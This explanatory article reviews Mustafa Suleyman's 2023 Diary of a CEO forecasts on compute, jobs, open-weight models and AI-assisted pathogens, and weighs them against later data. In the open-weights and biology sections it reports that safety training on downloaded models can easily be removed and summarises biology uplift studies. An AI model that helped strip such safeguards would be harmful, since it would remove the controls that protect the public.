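# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 Diary of a CEO interview: his forecasts on jobs, the spread of AI and containment

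## What did Suleyman predict in the interview, and how was it received?

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. On 4 September 2023 he appeared on businessman Steven Bartlett's podcast, The Diary of a CEO, for about an hour and three quarters. His book *The Coming Wave* came out the next day. Most of the conversation was about his claims that dangerous AI tools would reach a great many people within years and that governments and companies had to find a way to hold them back. Suleyman put dates on several of his claims, and the earliest of those dates are now close.

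### Suleyman and his book in 2023

Suleyman was 39 at the time. He had started DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, the brother of a school friend, and after the sale to Google he led efforts to put its research into products. He left in 2019 for a policy job at Google. David Shariatmadari, who interviewed him for the Guardian two days before the podcast (the website Evolution Systems reposted the piece), recalls a Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind had taken away his management duties after complaints about his style, for which Suleyman apologised. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI and became its chief executive. Inflection made Pi, a chatbot meant to be warmer than ChatGPT, so he was selling the technology he warned about. The episode's show notes, The Diary Of CEO's *Google's DeepMind Co-founder* (2023), put the company's value at $4 billion. Microsoft hired him to run its consumer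 AI division in March 2024, six months after the interview.

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* with the researcher Michael Bhaskar. The book covers AI and synthetic biology, the design and manufacture of DNA and living things. Shariatmadari identifies four features that make AI dangerous in Suleyman's account. It lets a few people do harm on a scale once possible only for states. Its designs improve faster than anyone can build safeguards. It is "omni-use", Suleyman's term for something that serves nearly any purpose, good or bad. And it can act without a person directing it. The book ends with ten proposals for dealing with these dangers. "The book is a provocation," Suleyman told Shariatmadari, adding that he hoped he was wrong but did not think so.

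Suleyman uses *containment* to mean keeping a technology under human control, which includes regulating it, limiting who can get it and sometimes declining to build it. *Proliferation* is the spread of a capability to more people as it becomes cheaper, smaller and easier to copy. An *open-weight model*, called "open source" in the interview, is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download and run. Its developer cannot take it back once people have downloaded it.

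### The dated claims

The table lists the claims for which Suleyman gave a timeframe. The timestamps come from a machine-generated transcript, and the calendar dates treat September 2023 as the start of each timeframe.

| Time | Claim | Suleyman's words | Horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:36 | Robots and new biological beings exist | "we will definitely have robots" | 2050 | 2050 |
| 26:18 | The best AI tools can create pandemic pathogens | "capable of creating new synthetic pandemic pathogens" | "a few years" | about 2026 to 2028 |
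| 28:13 | AI reaches a point where people could lose control of it | "it could get out of control" | five or ten years | 2028 or 2033 |
| 31:45 | Someone at home can download an extremely harmful AI tool | "that will be possible" | "the next five years" | September 2028 |
| 50:16 | Solar energy becomes cheap and widely available | "if not completely freely available" | 20 to 30 years | 2043 to 2053 |
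| 1:05:28 | AI does no existential harm | "I don't see that kind of existential harm" | "the next decade or two" | 2033 to 2043 |
| 1:10:34 | The world sets up a body to keep technology stable | "we have to invent" | 20 years | 2043 |
| 1:37:49 | Energy, food, health care and education become abundant | "radical abundance" | 30 years | 2053 |

Suleyman committed himself more firmly to some claims in the table than to others. He said the world needs a global body but did not predict that it would get one. His forecast of abundance answered Bartlett's question about what would follow if containment succeeded, so it depends on a success that he doubted elsewhere. "A few years" has no exact end. The claim at 28:13 gives two dates but says only that something "could" happen, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Only the claim at 31:45 has a clear deadline in the near future, and its vivid details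 came from Bartlett. He described "a kid in Russia" downloading something incredibly harmful in his bedroom, and Suleyman agreed that this would be possible within five years.

Suleyman expected AI-made pandemic pathogens in a few years but ruled out existential harm for a decade or two. He was probably using "existential" only for AI displacing humanity as the dominant species, which he and Bartlett had been discussing in connection with 2050, and not for a pandemic that people start with the help of AI. Two weeks later, Paolo Confino (2023), in *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*, reported for Fortune that Suleyman wanted to talk about "like 101 more practical issues" instead. This fits what he had told Bartlett about the near term, though it sounds like a reversal. He had also admitted to Bartlett that he struggled to see how things would play out thirty years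 ahead.

Suleyman gave no dated forecast of job losses in the interview. He mentioned job loss as one of people's fears about AI, and he criticised the habit of answering that new jobs have always appeared. He uses the term "pessimism-aversion trap" for the wider habit of avoiding a frightening conclusion by assuming that things will work out. He guessed that not everybody would be working in 2200. Near the end he looked forward to freeing people from "the shackles of work", without naming a year. His five-to-ten-year forecast about white-collar work comes from a conference in May 2023, not this interview.

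### The arithmetic behind the forecasts

Suleyman made his forecasts by extending trends, above all the growth in compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. He described watching an early program in DeepMind's office before 2013 take ten or fifteen seconds to draw a handwritten number seven. After that, he said, realistic pictures and video were predictable, because they needed the same methods with more data and more compute. Language surprised him, because he had not expected the approach to work where the next word could be almost anything.

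He then gave figures. DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari video games took "two petaflops" to train, and Inflection's largest model in 2023 took 10 billion petaflops. Engineers often use "petaflop" for a speed, but Suleyman was using it for an amount, a million billion calculations. The sum runs as follows:

- Atari system, 2013: 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations
- Inflection's largest model, 2023: 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁵ calculations
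- Growth over ten years: 10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 5 billion
- Growth per year: the tenth root of 5 billion, or about 9.3

His statement that compute had grown tenfold "every single year" is therefore a fair rounding of his own two numbers, which imply 9.3-fold annual growth, but it overstates growth in the field. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that compute for frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release, grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% confidence interval 4.9 to 5.7). After about 2018 the rate was nearer 4.2. Ten years of 5.3-fold growth multiplies compute by about 17 million, roughly 290 times less than Suleyman's 5 billion.

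Nearly all of that difference comes from his starting point. The Atari program was a small research system even for its time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the record-setting models of 2009 to 2016 used between about 6 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations, so the least demanding of them took some thirty times as many as the Atari program. Inflection's model was close to the largest in existence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, only twice as many as Inflection used. Suleyman's comparison therefore adds the gap between small and large models to the growth over time. Running Epoch AI's 5.3-fold rate backwards from 10²⁵ gives a starting point of about 6 × 10¹⁷ in 2013, well within the range for record-setting models of the period.

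The "ten x" figure is easier to defend for language models alone. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. But its researchers suggest that these models began far below the largest systems in other branches of AI and were catching up. Growth among the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around the middle of 2020, once they had caught up, but Suleyman was still using the faster rate three years later.

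The slower rate has continued since the interview. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives a growth rate of fivefold a year for frontier language models. Three years of tenfold annual growth from Inflection's 10²⁵ would have produced a training run of 10²⁸ calculations by now. The largest run in Epoch AI's key findings, for the 2025 model Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶, a twentieth of that.

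Despite the error, Suleyman was right about the direction of the trend and the importance of compute. Fivefold annual growth is still enormous, more than 3,000-fold in five years, and Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. But he never showed Bartlett how a given amount of compute leads to a given danger in a given year, so none of the dates in the table follows from the calculation. The five-year claim rests on a different trend, that models become smaller and cheaper after they appear. By 2023, he said, anyone could download a model that matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and was 60 or 70 times smaller. For biology he relied on a third trend, the millionfold fall since 2000 in the cost of reading a genome.

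### Reactions to the episode

Little was written about the interview itself, and neither the show notes nor the news stories give an audience figure. The press took up one passage of about three minutes, from 25:52 to 28:43. Every remark attributed to the podcast in The Independent's *AI can help generate synthetic viruses and spark pandemics* and Noor Al-Sibai's *Former Google Exec Warns AI Could Create a Deadly Plague* comes from that passage. The New York Post's story, which survives in part as Lifeboat Foundation's *Ex-Google executive fears AI will be used to create ‘more lethal pandemics’*, also opens with it.

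After Suleyman explained in the interview how cheap it was becoming to read and manufacture DNA, Bartlett asked about the implications. Suleyman answered that the "darkest scenario there" was that people would experiment with engineered pathogens that might, by accident or by design, spread faster or kill more people. He said the best AI tools would be able to create such pathogens in a few years, and that access to those tools had to be restricted. Bartlett then imagined asking an AI for a deadly virus made to order. Suleyman replied by describing rivalry between countries, each of which would want the weapon because the others might get it, and did not discuss whether the request would work.

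The podcast's own title is blunter. The Diary Of A CEO's *Google DeepMind Co-founder* (2023) continues with "AI Could Release A Deadly Virus". In the conversation, people would release the virus, using AI as one of their tools. The title has some basis because Suleyman did say the tools would be capable of creating pathogens, but a listener who knew only the title would expect a machine acting on its own. The episode has also circulated under a vaguer title about AI becoming "More Dangerous And Threatening".

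Suleyman's words changed further as the story spread. The Independent and Al-Sibai both quote him as saying "We can't let just anyone have access to them", but that sentence does not appear in the transcript. It seems to be a paraphrase of his statement that society had to restrict access to compute, to the software that runs the models and to cloud services. Al-Sibai compared his plan to a NATO strategy for nuclear weapons, but Suleyman had compared it to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. By 10 September the story had reached Ukraine, where Dmytro Ivancheskul (2023), in *AI could create deadly virus*, quoted him from Futurism, which had published Al-Sibai's story, in wording that had changed again.

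The podcaster Christopher Lind responded to the whole conversation in an episode of his own show, *Steven Bartlett's Diary of a CEO with Google DeepMind Co-Founder Mustafa Suleyman*. The episode focused on whether containment is possible and whether it is the only way to avoid disaster. Lind called Suleyman's view of containment "intriguing" and said he agreed with him on some points and disagreed on others.

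### Reviews of the book

*The Coming Wave* drew far more comment, most of it respectful. The Financial Times shortlisted it for its business book of the year, and Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review. The book's own website quotes the historian Niall Ferguson, who called it "the book you cannot afford not to read".

The most detailed criticism came from Scott Shapiro (2023), in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, which the Guardian published four days after the podcast. Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, found Suleyman most compelling on what the new technologies could do but was unconvinced by the rest. He pointed out that AI has had "winters" before, long periods when progress stalled and funding dried up, and that Suleyman ignored the chance of another. He also argued that societies push back, citing a Chinese court that sent a scientist to prison for editing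 the genes of twin girls, and noted that no similar case had come to light since. Suleyman proposed that companies spend 20% of their research budgets on safety and that countries sign an international treaty, but Shapiro objected that he didn't explain why companies would agree or who would enforce the treaty. Shapiro also asked why AI could not solve containment if, as Suleyman believed, it was going to solve climate change.

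The first of these objections has held up worst, because no AI winter came and compute has kept growing at the pace Epoch AI measured before. The objection about enforcement is stronger, because it holds however fast AI advances. Shapiro also noticed that the book is mainly about "merely smart" AI in many hands rather than a superintelligence that turns on its makers, a point that the headlines about the podcast obscured.

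Later reviewers disagreed about how frightened Suleyman should be. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, writing for Air University, thought Suleyman's book well researched but "overly alarmist" and lacking a detailed treatment of synthetic biology. Carl Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, called it informative and bold but "ultimately unsatisfying". *Book review*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many readers take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, criticized Suleyman for being mostly "vague about what failure looks like". His remark to Bartlett that AI "could get out of control" in five or ten years could also be called vague, since he didn't specify what event would show that this had happened.

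## Is AI taking white-collar jobs on the timetable he gave?

### Work and income in the interview

Suleyman said less to Bartlett about when AI would change people's work than about how they might live afterwards. In *AI is becoming more dangerous*, a machine-made transcript of the episode, he listed the reassurances he had come to distrust: "we've always created new jobs", technology has never permanently displaced jobs, and unemployment is at an all-time low. He counted these as examples of the pessimism-aversion trap, though he did not argue that any was false.

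Suleyman said that many people don't want to work, and he hoped that in the longer term AI would free them to follow their passions. Bartlett suggested universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, employed or not. Suleyman had long supported the idea but doubted that it would "quite take that form" of a monthly cheque. He expected AI to make basic goods so cheap that people would depend less on an income, and imagined them using almost free energy to desalinate water and grow food in a desert.

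Suleyman expected cheap solar energy between 2043 and 2053, but expected office work to change much sooner. Someone who lost a job in 2030 would still pay ordinary prices for more than a decade.

### The forecasts from 2023 to 2026

Suleyman gave his dated forecast on 9 May 2023, four months before the podcast, at the GIC Bridge Forum, a conference in San Francisco. *DeepMind cofounder warns governments seriously need to find solutions* (Hetzner, 2023) relays his words from the Financial Times. He said that within five to ten years, or between May 2028 and May 2033, "many of the tasks in white-collar land will look very different". He also expected "a serious number of losers", unhappy and agitated, who would need "material compensation" from governments. He did not say how many losers there would be, or by when. Work can also look very different without anyone losing a job, so the forecast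 would be hard to prove wrong even in 2033.

Eight months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he sounded calmer. *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool* (Daniel, 2024) reports that he expected AI to make people smarter and more productive "for the next couple decades", which runs to about 2044. He said that in the long term the tools would replace labour if society left them "completely to the market", though he also called their long-term effect "an open question". Either he had become less worried since 2023, or he had meant then that a minority of workers would lose out while most gained.

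By February 2026 Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division, and his timetable had shortened to months. He told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* quotes him naming lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. According to Deseret News (2026), he also predicted that within two to three years AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would handle the workflow of large institutions more efficiently.

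Suleyman made his latest forecast on 7 December 2026, at the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco. He said models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, calls this "slightly roomier" than the February version. It extends the deadline by up to 16 months. It also omits the words "fully automated", so it would come true if models outperformed people, even if no employer had yet handed those tasks over to them. The new forecast is bolder in one respect, because in February he spoke only of models matching people.

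### Did he say tasks or jobs?

A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a contract, and a job is all the tasks a person is paid to do. Much of the press turned February's forecast about tasks into one about jobs. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported the word "tasks" correctly, but Fortune wrote in its headline that "all white-collar work" would be automated. In an article, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) wrote that he had given people 12 to 18 months before AI completely absorbed their jobs.

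In June, Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's podcast Decoder, read the forecast back to Suleyman in the episode *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. Suleyman interrupted him, saying, "I said tasks." He explained that automating parts of a role "does not necessarily mean that the role goes away at all". He said people would do the routine parts faster and spend more time on judgment and creative work.

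Suleyman did say "tasks", twice in the February passage and once in the forecast of May 2023. But Patel replied, also correctly, that nothing in the quotation distinguished tasks from jobs. Suleyman had listed occupations and said that AI would fully automate most of what people in them do, without suggesting that the occupations would survive. He told Patel that the distinction was perhaps "too nuanced even for the Financial Times", then partly conceded the point by saying that in the longer run AI would automate more and more "tasks, jobs, roles". In 2023 he had gone straight from saying that tasks would change to saying that there would be a serious number of losers, so he does not seem to have thought then that the distinction would protect many people.

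Patel also asked whether public hostility to AI had changed the way he talked. Suleyman said his views had not changed in six months and pointed to the warnings in his book. Even so, his reassurance about roles resembles the kind of answer he had criticised on Bartlett's podcast.

In October he seemed to lean further towards reassurance. *10年内仅5%* (2026), a story on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that on 6 October he posted on X an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. Acemoglu thinks AI could technically automate about 20% of work but that slow adoption will hold the figure to about 5% over ten years. The story includes no comment from Suleyman, so the post is not evidence that he agrees. The 5% figure is consistent with what he had told Patel about jobs, but the 20% is hard to reconcile with his own forecasts that AI will master most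 professional tasks by 2028 at the latest.

Acemoglu argues that a technology can work long before it becomes a useful product. 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay behind the estimate, gives his example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program. It was already 95% accurate in 1997, yet consumers got little from speech recognition for the next two decades. He thinks AI is still far from reliable and general enough to take over whole jobs. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *AI Can Only Do 5% of Jobs, Says MIT Economist* (2024) reported his estimate in October 2024, and he has not changed it despite two years of rapid progress in the models. Keeping it is reasonable if slow adoption is what limits job losses, but it is a weakness if the limit is what the models can do.

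### How a job can outlast most of its tasks

Take an accounting firm with 100 clients. Each client needs four hours of an accountant's time a week, so the firm has 400 hours of work and employs ten accountants for 40 hours each. AI then takes over tasks that used to fill 2.4 of the four hours, or 60% of the job. That leaves 1.6 hours, and checking the AI's work adds another 0.4, so each client now needs two hours. The number of accountants depends on how many clients the firm has:

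| Situation | Clients | Hours per client | Total hours | Accountants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 4 | 400 | 10 |
| AI, same demand | 100 | 2 | 200 | 5 |
| AI, demand doubles | 200 | 2 | 400 | 10 |
| AI, demand triples | 300 | 2 | 600 | 15 |

Demand might grow because the firm charges less, or because clients ask for work that was once too expensive. The firm could also keep all ten accountants by giving each client twice the attention. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) suggests that more output could also create more work in co-ordination and decision-making.

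This is less reassuring as automation approaches 100%. If AI left only twelve minutes of human work per client, the firm would need 2,000 clients to keep ten accountants busy. Suleyman said "most, if not all" in February, and the difference between "most" and "all" matters a great deal to accountants.

Several commentators expect an outcome near the middle of the table. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. The labour economist Guy Berger expects more disruption within roles than across them, spread over years and probably decades. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and longer-lasting.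 He still expects falling wages and costly moves for many of the people affected, which is consistent with Suleyman's view that some people will lose out.

### What models can do and what firms have adopted

Suleyman judges the models partly by his own use of them. He told Patel that his AI assistant writes a daily briefing better than his chief of staff can. Patel doubted that success at summarising email proved much about other kinds of work.

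Suleyman's other evidence, benchmark scores, has a similar limit. He said Microsoft's new reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on benchmarks, but that Microsoft had not yet deployed it at scale. Acemoglu doubts that such results carry over to ordinary workplaces. According to IT之家's summary of the essay behind the 5% estimate, he grants that models write code and read medical scans impressively under laboratory conditions but finds that they do less well once firms deploy them. Engineers spend a lot of time debugging AI-written code, and doctors struggle to combine their own expertise with the tools.

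Coding has changed quickly, however. In February 2026 Angelo cited a study by the nonprofit METR in which software developers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. By June Suleyman was telling Patel that models had matched people at coding within six months, and he expected other work to follow. Patel, whose background is in law, objected that a programmer can see at once whether code runs, while a lawyer's mistake may emerge only in front of a judge. Suleyman replied that recognising good code also takes judgment, and that models had learned to converse well without any automatic check on their answers.

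Adoption is further behind. According to a Thomson Reuters report that Angelo cites, lawyers, accountants and auditors were still trying AI out in 2025 on narrow tasks such as document review and routine analysis, and their productivity had risen only marginally. Heavy use can also be wasteful. Patel mentioned that Amazon had taken down an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were cheating to climb it. Suleyman answered that people tell him every day how much AI has improved their output.

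For February's forecast to come true in practice, firms would have to automate most of their lawyers' and accountants' tasks by August 2027. Two years is very little time to go from trials on document review to automation on that scale, even if models are good enough by then. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone a company reaches in the lab "will suddenly put us all out of work", though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

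### What has happened to employment

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records up to June 2026 from ADP, a company that handles pay for about one in six American workers. The paper compares occupations with high and low exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and separates workers by age. It found no widespread job displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

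The 19% means that young workers' employment in exposed jobs stands at 81, where it would be 100 if it had kept pace. Firms can open that gap simply by hiring fewer graduates, so it does not mean they dismissed a fifth of their young staff. The first version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), found a 13% relative decline after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, and the gap has widened steadily since. AI may not have caused all of it, because some of the decline in early-career hiring may have begun before ChatGPT came out. Still, the gap keeps growing as the models improve, and only among the young, which makes it the clearest sign so far of the losers Suleyman predicted.

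Sarah Dong, a strategist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, finds the job market weak in marketing, graphic design, customer service and tech, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Unemployment among early-career tech workers has risen above the average for the tech industry, which fits the payroll study. In August the bank described AI's effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October it warned in a memo that they had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Much of the work in these industries is the desk work Suleyman had in mind, and he included marketing in his list in February.

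The number of layoffs is still small. Dong counts 208,000 job cuts that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, according to Wilkins. That averages about 5,000 a month, and there were only about 1,200 in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, weighs the total against 319,000 construction jobs building data centres, but a laid-off marketer is unlikely to get one of those jobs, and they end when the data centres are built. The count is also a poor measure of what AI has done, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and it leaves out people they never hired.

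Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and that their search for a new job lasts about five weeks longer. Young people seem to have more trouble getting into exposed occupations, while older people seem to have more trouble recovering from a job loss.

Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one worker in eleven, nearly twice Acemoglu's share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). He found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank therefore considers the wave delayed and expects employers to keep hiring and firing little for another year. Sceptics quoted there think that bosses keep people for reasons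 that have little to do with output, which could hold layoffs down for longer. If Briggs is right, the absence of a layoff wave in 2026 is weak evidence about 2028 to 2033, because a single recession in those years could trigger the delayed cuts.

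## Have powerful AI tools spread, and have they caused the harms he feared?

### From a few companies to a home computer

Employers can delay automating their staff's work, but that does nothing to slow misuse, because someone who has downloaded a model can use it without waiting for an employer. Suleyman described to Bartlett how a powerful model would reach such a person. A few companies, including Google, OpenAI and his own Inflection, spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a frontier model. Within a few years, other developers reproduce its abilities in a smaller model that costs less to run. Some publish the weights, and then anyone with a suitable computer can use the model.

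Developers can make do with a smaller model if they train it on far more data than its size would seem to call for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. The developer pays for the extra training once, and everyone who runs the small model afterwards saves money. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method known as distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. If so, competitors can copy some of a model's capabilities by training on the answers its developer sells, even if the developer keeps the weights secret.

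Suleyman gave the example of GPT-3, saying that anyone could now download a version 60 or 70 times smaller. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so the smaller model would have between 2.5 and 2.9 billion. At two bytes per parameter, it would need less than 6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 350 for GPT-3, and would run on a laptop.

An open model of about that size had outscored GPT-3 on exam questions well before the interview. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9%. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022) reports 52.4% for Flan-T5 XL, which has 3 billion parameters, making it about 58 times smaller. Google published its weights in October 2022. Suleyman's figure was about right on this test. The comparison favors the small model, though, because Google had fine-tuned it on a large collection of tasks that included question answering, and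 GPT-3 had not been trained this way. A version of Meta's Llama 2 without that kind of fine-tuning scored 45.3% in July 2023, but with 7 billion parameters it is only 25 times smaller than GPT-3.

GPT-3 was an easy target, however, because it was three years old and the models behind ChatGPT were much better. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored Llama 2's largest version at 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 on a composite of four tests. According to the firm, open models did not close that gap until July 2024.

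### How far open models trail now

Open models now trail closed ones by months, though how many depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does much the same with its own index. Two other comparisons cover only cyber skills: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

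| What the comparison covers | Source | Open models trail by |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General index, Amazon Ergo (US), 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cyber skills, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | Lee and Barry | 6 to 7 months |
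| Nine public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some open models score well on public tests partly because they were prepared for them. Open-weight models also struggled, even on well-defined tasks, when Epoch AI researchers tested six models on work from their own office, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. For real work, harmful or not, open models are probably further behind the frontier than the general indexes indicate.

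The gap between open models and the frontier is also not clearly closing. Raschka finds that Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Open models have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier, and Suleyman's forecast depended only on that.

However, some published models are too large to run on a home computer. Ergo has roughly a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. A top gaming graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes, so most people would have to rent a server to run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough for a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, a home computer can now do about what the best models could do in December 2025.

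Prices have fallen faster than Suleyman's remarks suggested. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it had fallen 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the decline as 47% a quarter, which compounds to about the same yearly rate. At that pace, a result that cost $100 would cost about 59 cents two years later.

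Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline in the posted prices of 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halve each year, but the cost of a completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models use so much more text to reach an answer. The two findings are compatible because Zhu measures what the market charges, while Roodman looks for the cheapest model that can still reach an old score. Roodman's figure is closer to what Suleyman meant by proliferation, since someone who wants last year's ability can choose the cheapest model that has it. But exam questions are short, and the cost of a long task, such as breaking into a network, may not be falling as fast.

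Many American companies have adopted the cheap Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far these models have spread. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) also names Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as a user of Chinese models. The two committee chairmen compare this adoption to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. They worry more about dependence on China than about misuse, and one of their remedies is for Americans to build competing open-weight models.

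### Whether to publish the weights

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it loses these controls over every downloaded copy. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's own tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it resisted some kinds of manipulation better than other Chinese models.

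Suleyman wanted governments to restrict access to the most capable tools and to oversee open-source developers as well as companies like his. He admitted that this would hurt people with good intentions, especially small developers who would struggle to comply, and said they would be "pissed off, understandably". He still favoured restrictions because some people with access would take risks that affected everyone else, perhaps only out of curiosity. He also headed a company selling a closed model and stood to gain from weaker open competition, so his argument should be checked, though his interest doesn't make it wrong.

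The case for open models has grown stronger since 2023. AISI estimates that a long cyber test cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 on the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so open models put pressure on prices. Users can run them without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue the version they rely on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to a model's weights. Defenders can also adapt an open model to their own systems.

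Suleyman partly shared the hope behind this. Near the end of the interview he imagined people using AI to take control of their own lives, and said, "That's what proliferation of power means." Less than a minute later he described failure as "a mass proliferation of power" that reaches people with bad intentions. He wanted to spread the benefits without giving those people more power, but once a model's weights are published, they can use it too.

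Developers can also delay a model's release. Abdullahi writes in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 to finish safety work. It published them within weeks. A delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but it does not change what people can do with the model once they have it. Whether a delayed release is a good compromise depends on how much harm people do with open models, which differs from one field to another.

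### Biology

Suleyman's darkest scenario was an engineered pathogen. Researchers test how close it has come by measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with other available means. The results depend heavily on whether the task is done on paper or in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people without specialist training on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that stand in for steps in working with viruses. Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the group with only the internet. The AI group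 did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold advantage on a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even hindered the novices.

The laboratory trial is the better guide to Suleyman's scenario, because someone would have to physically make the pathogen. Its results are reassuring about amateurs using the models of mid-2025. They are weak evidence about trained biologists, who start with the practical skills the novices lacked, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. Open models have also since passed the mid-2025 level. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, so a model with removable safeguards can now give people at least as much help as the participants had.

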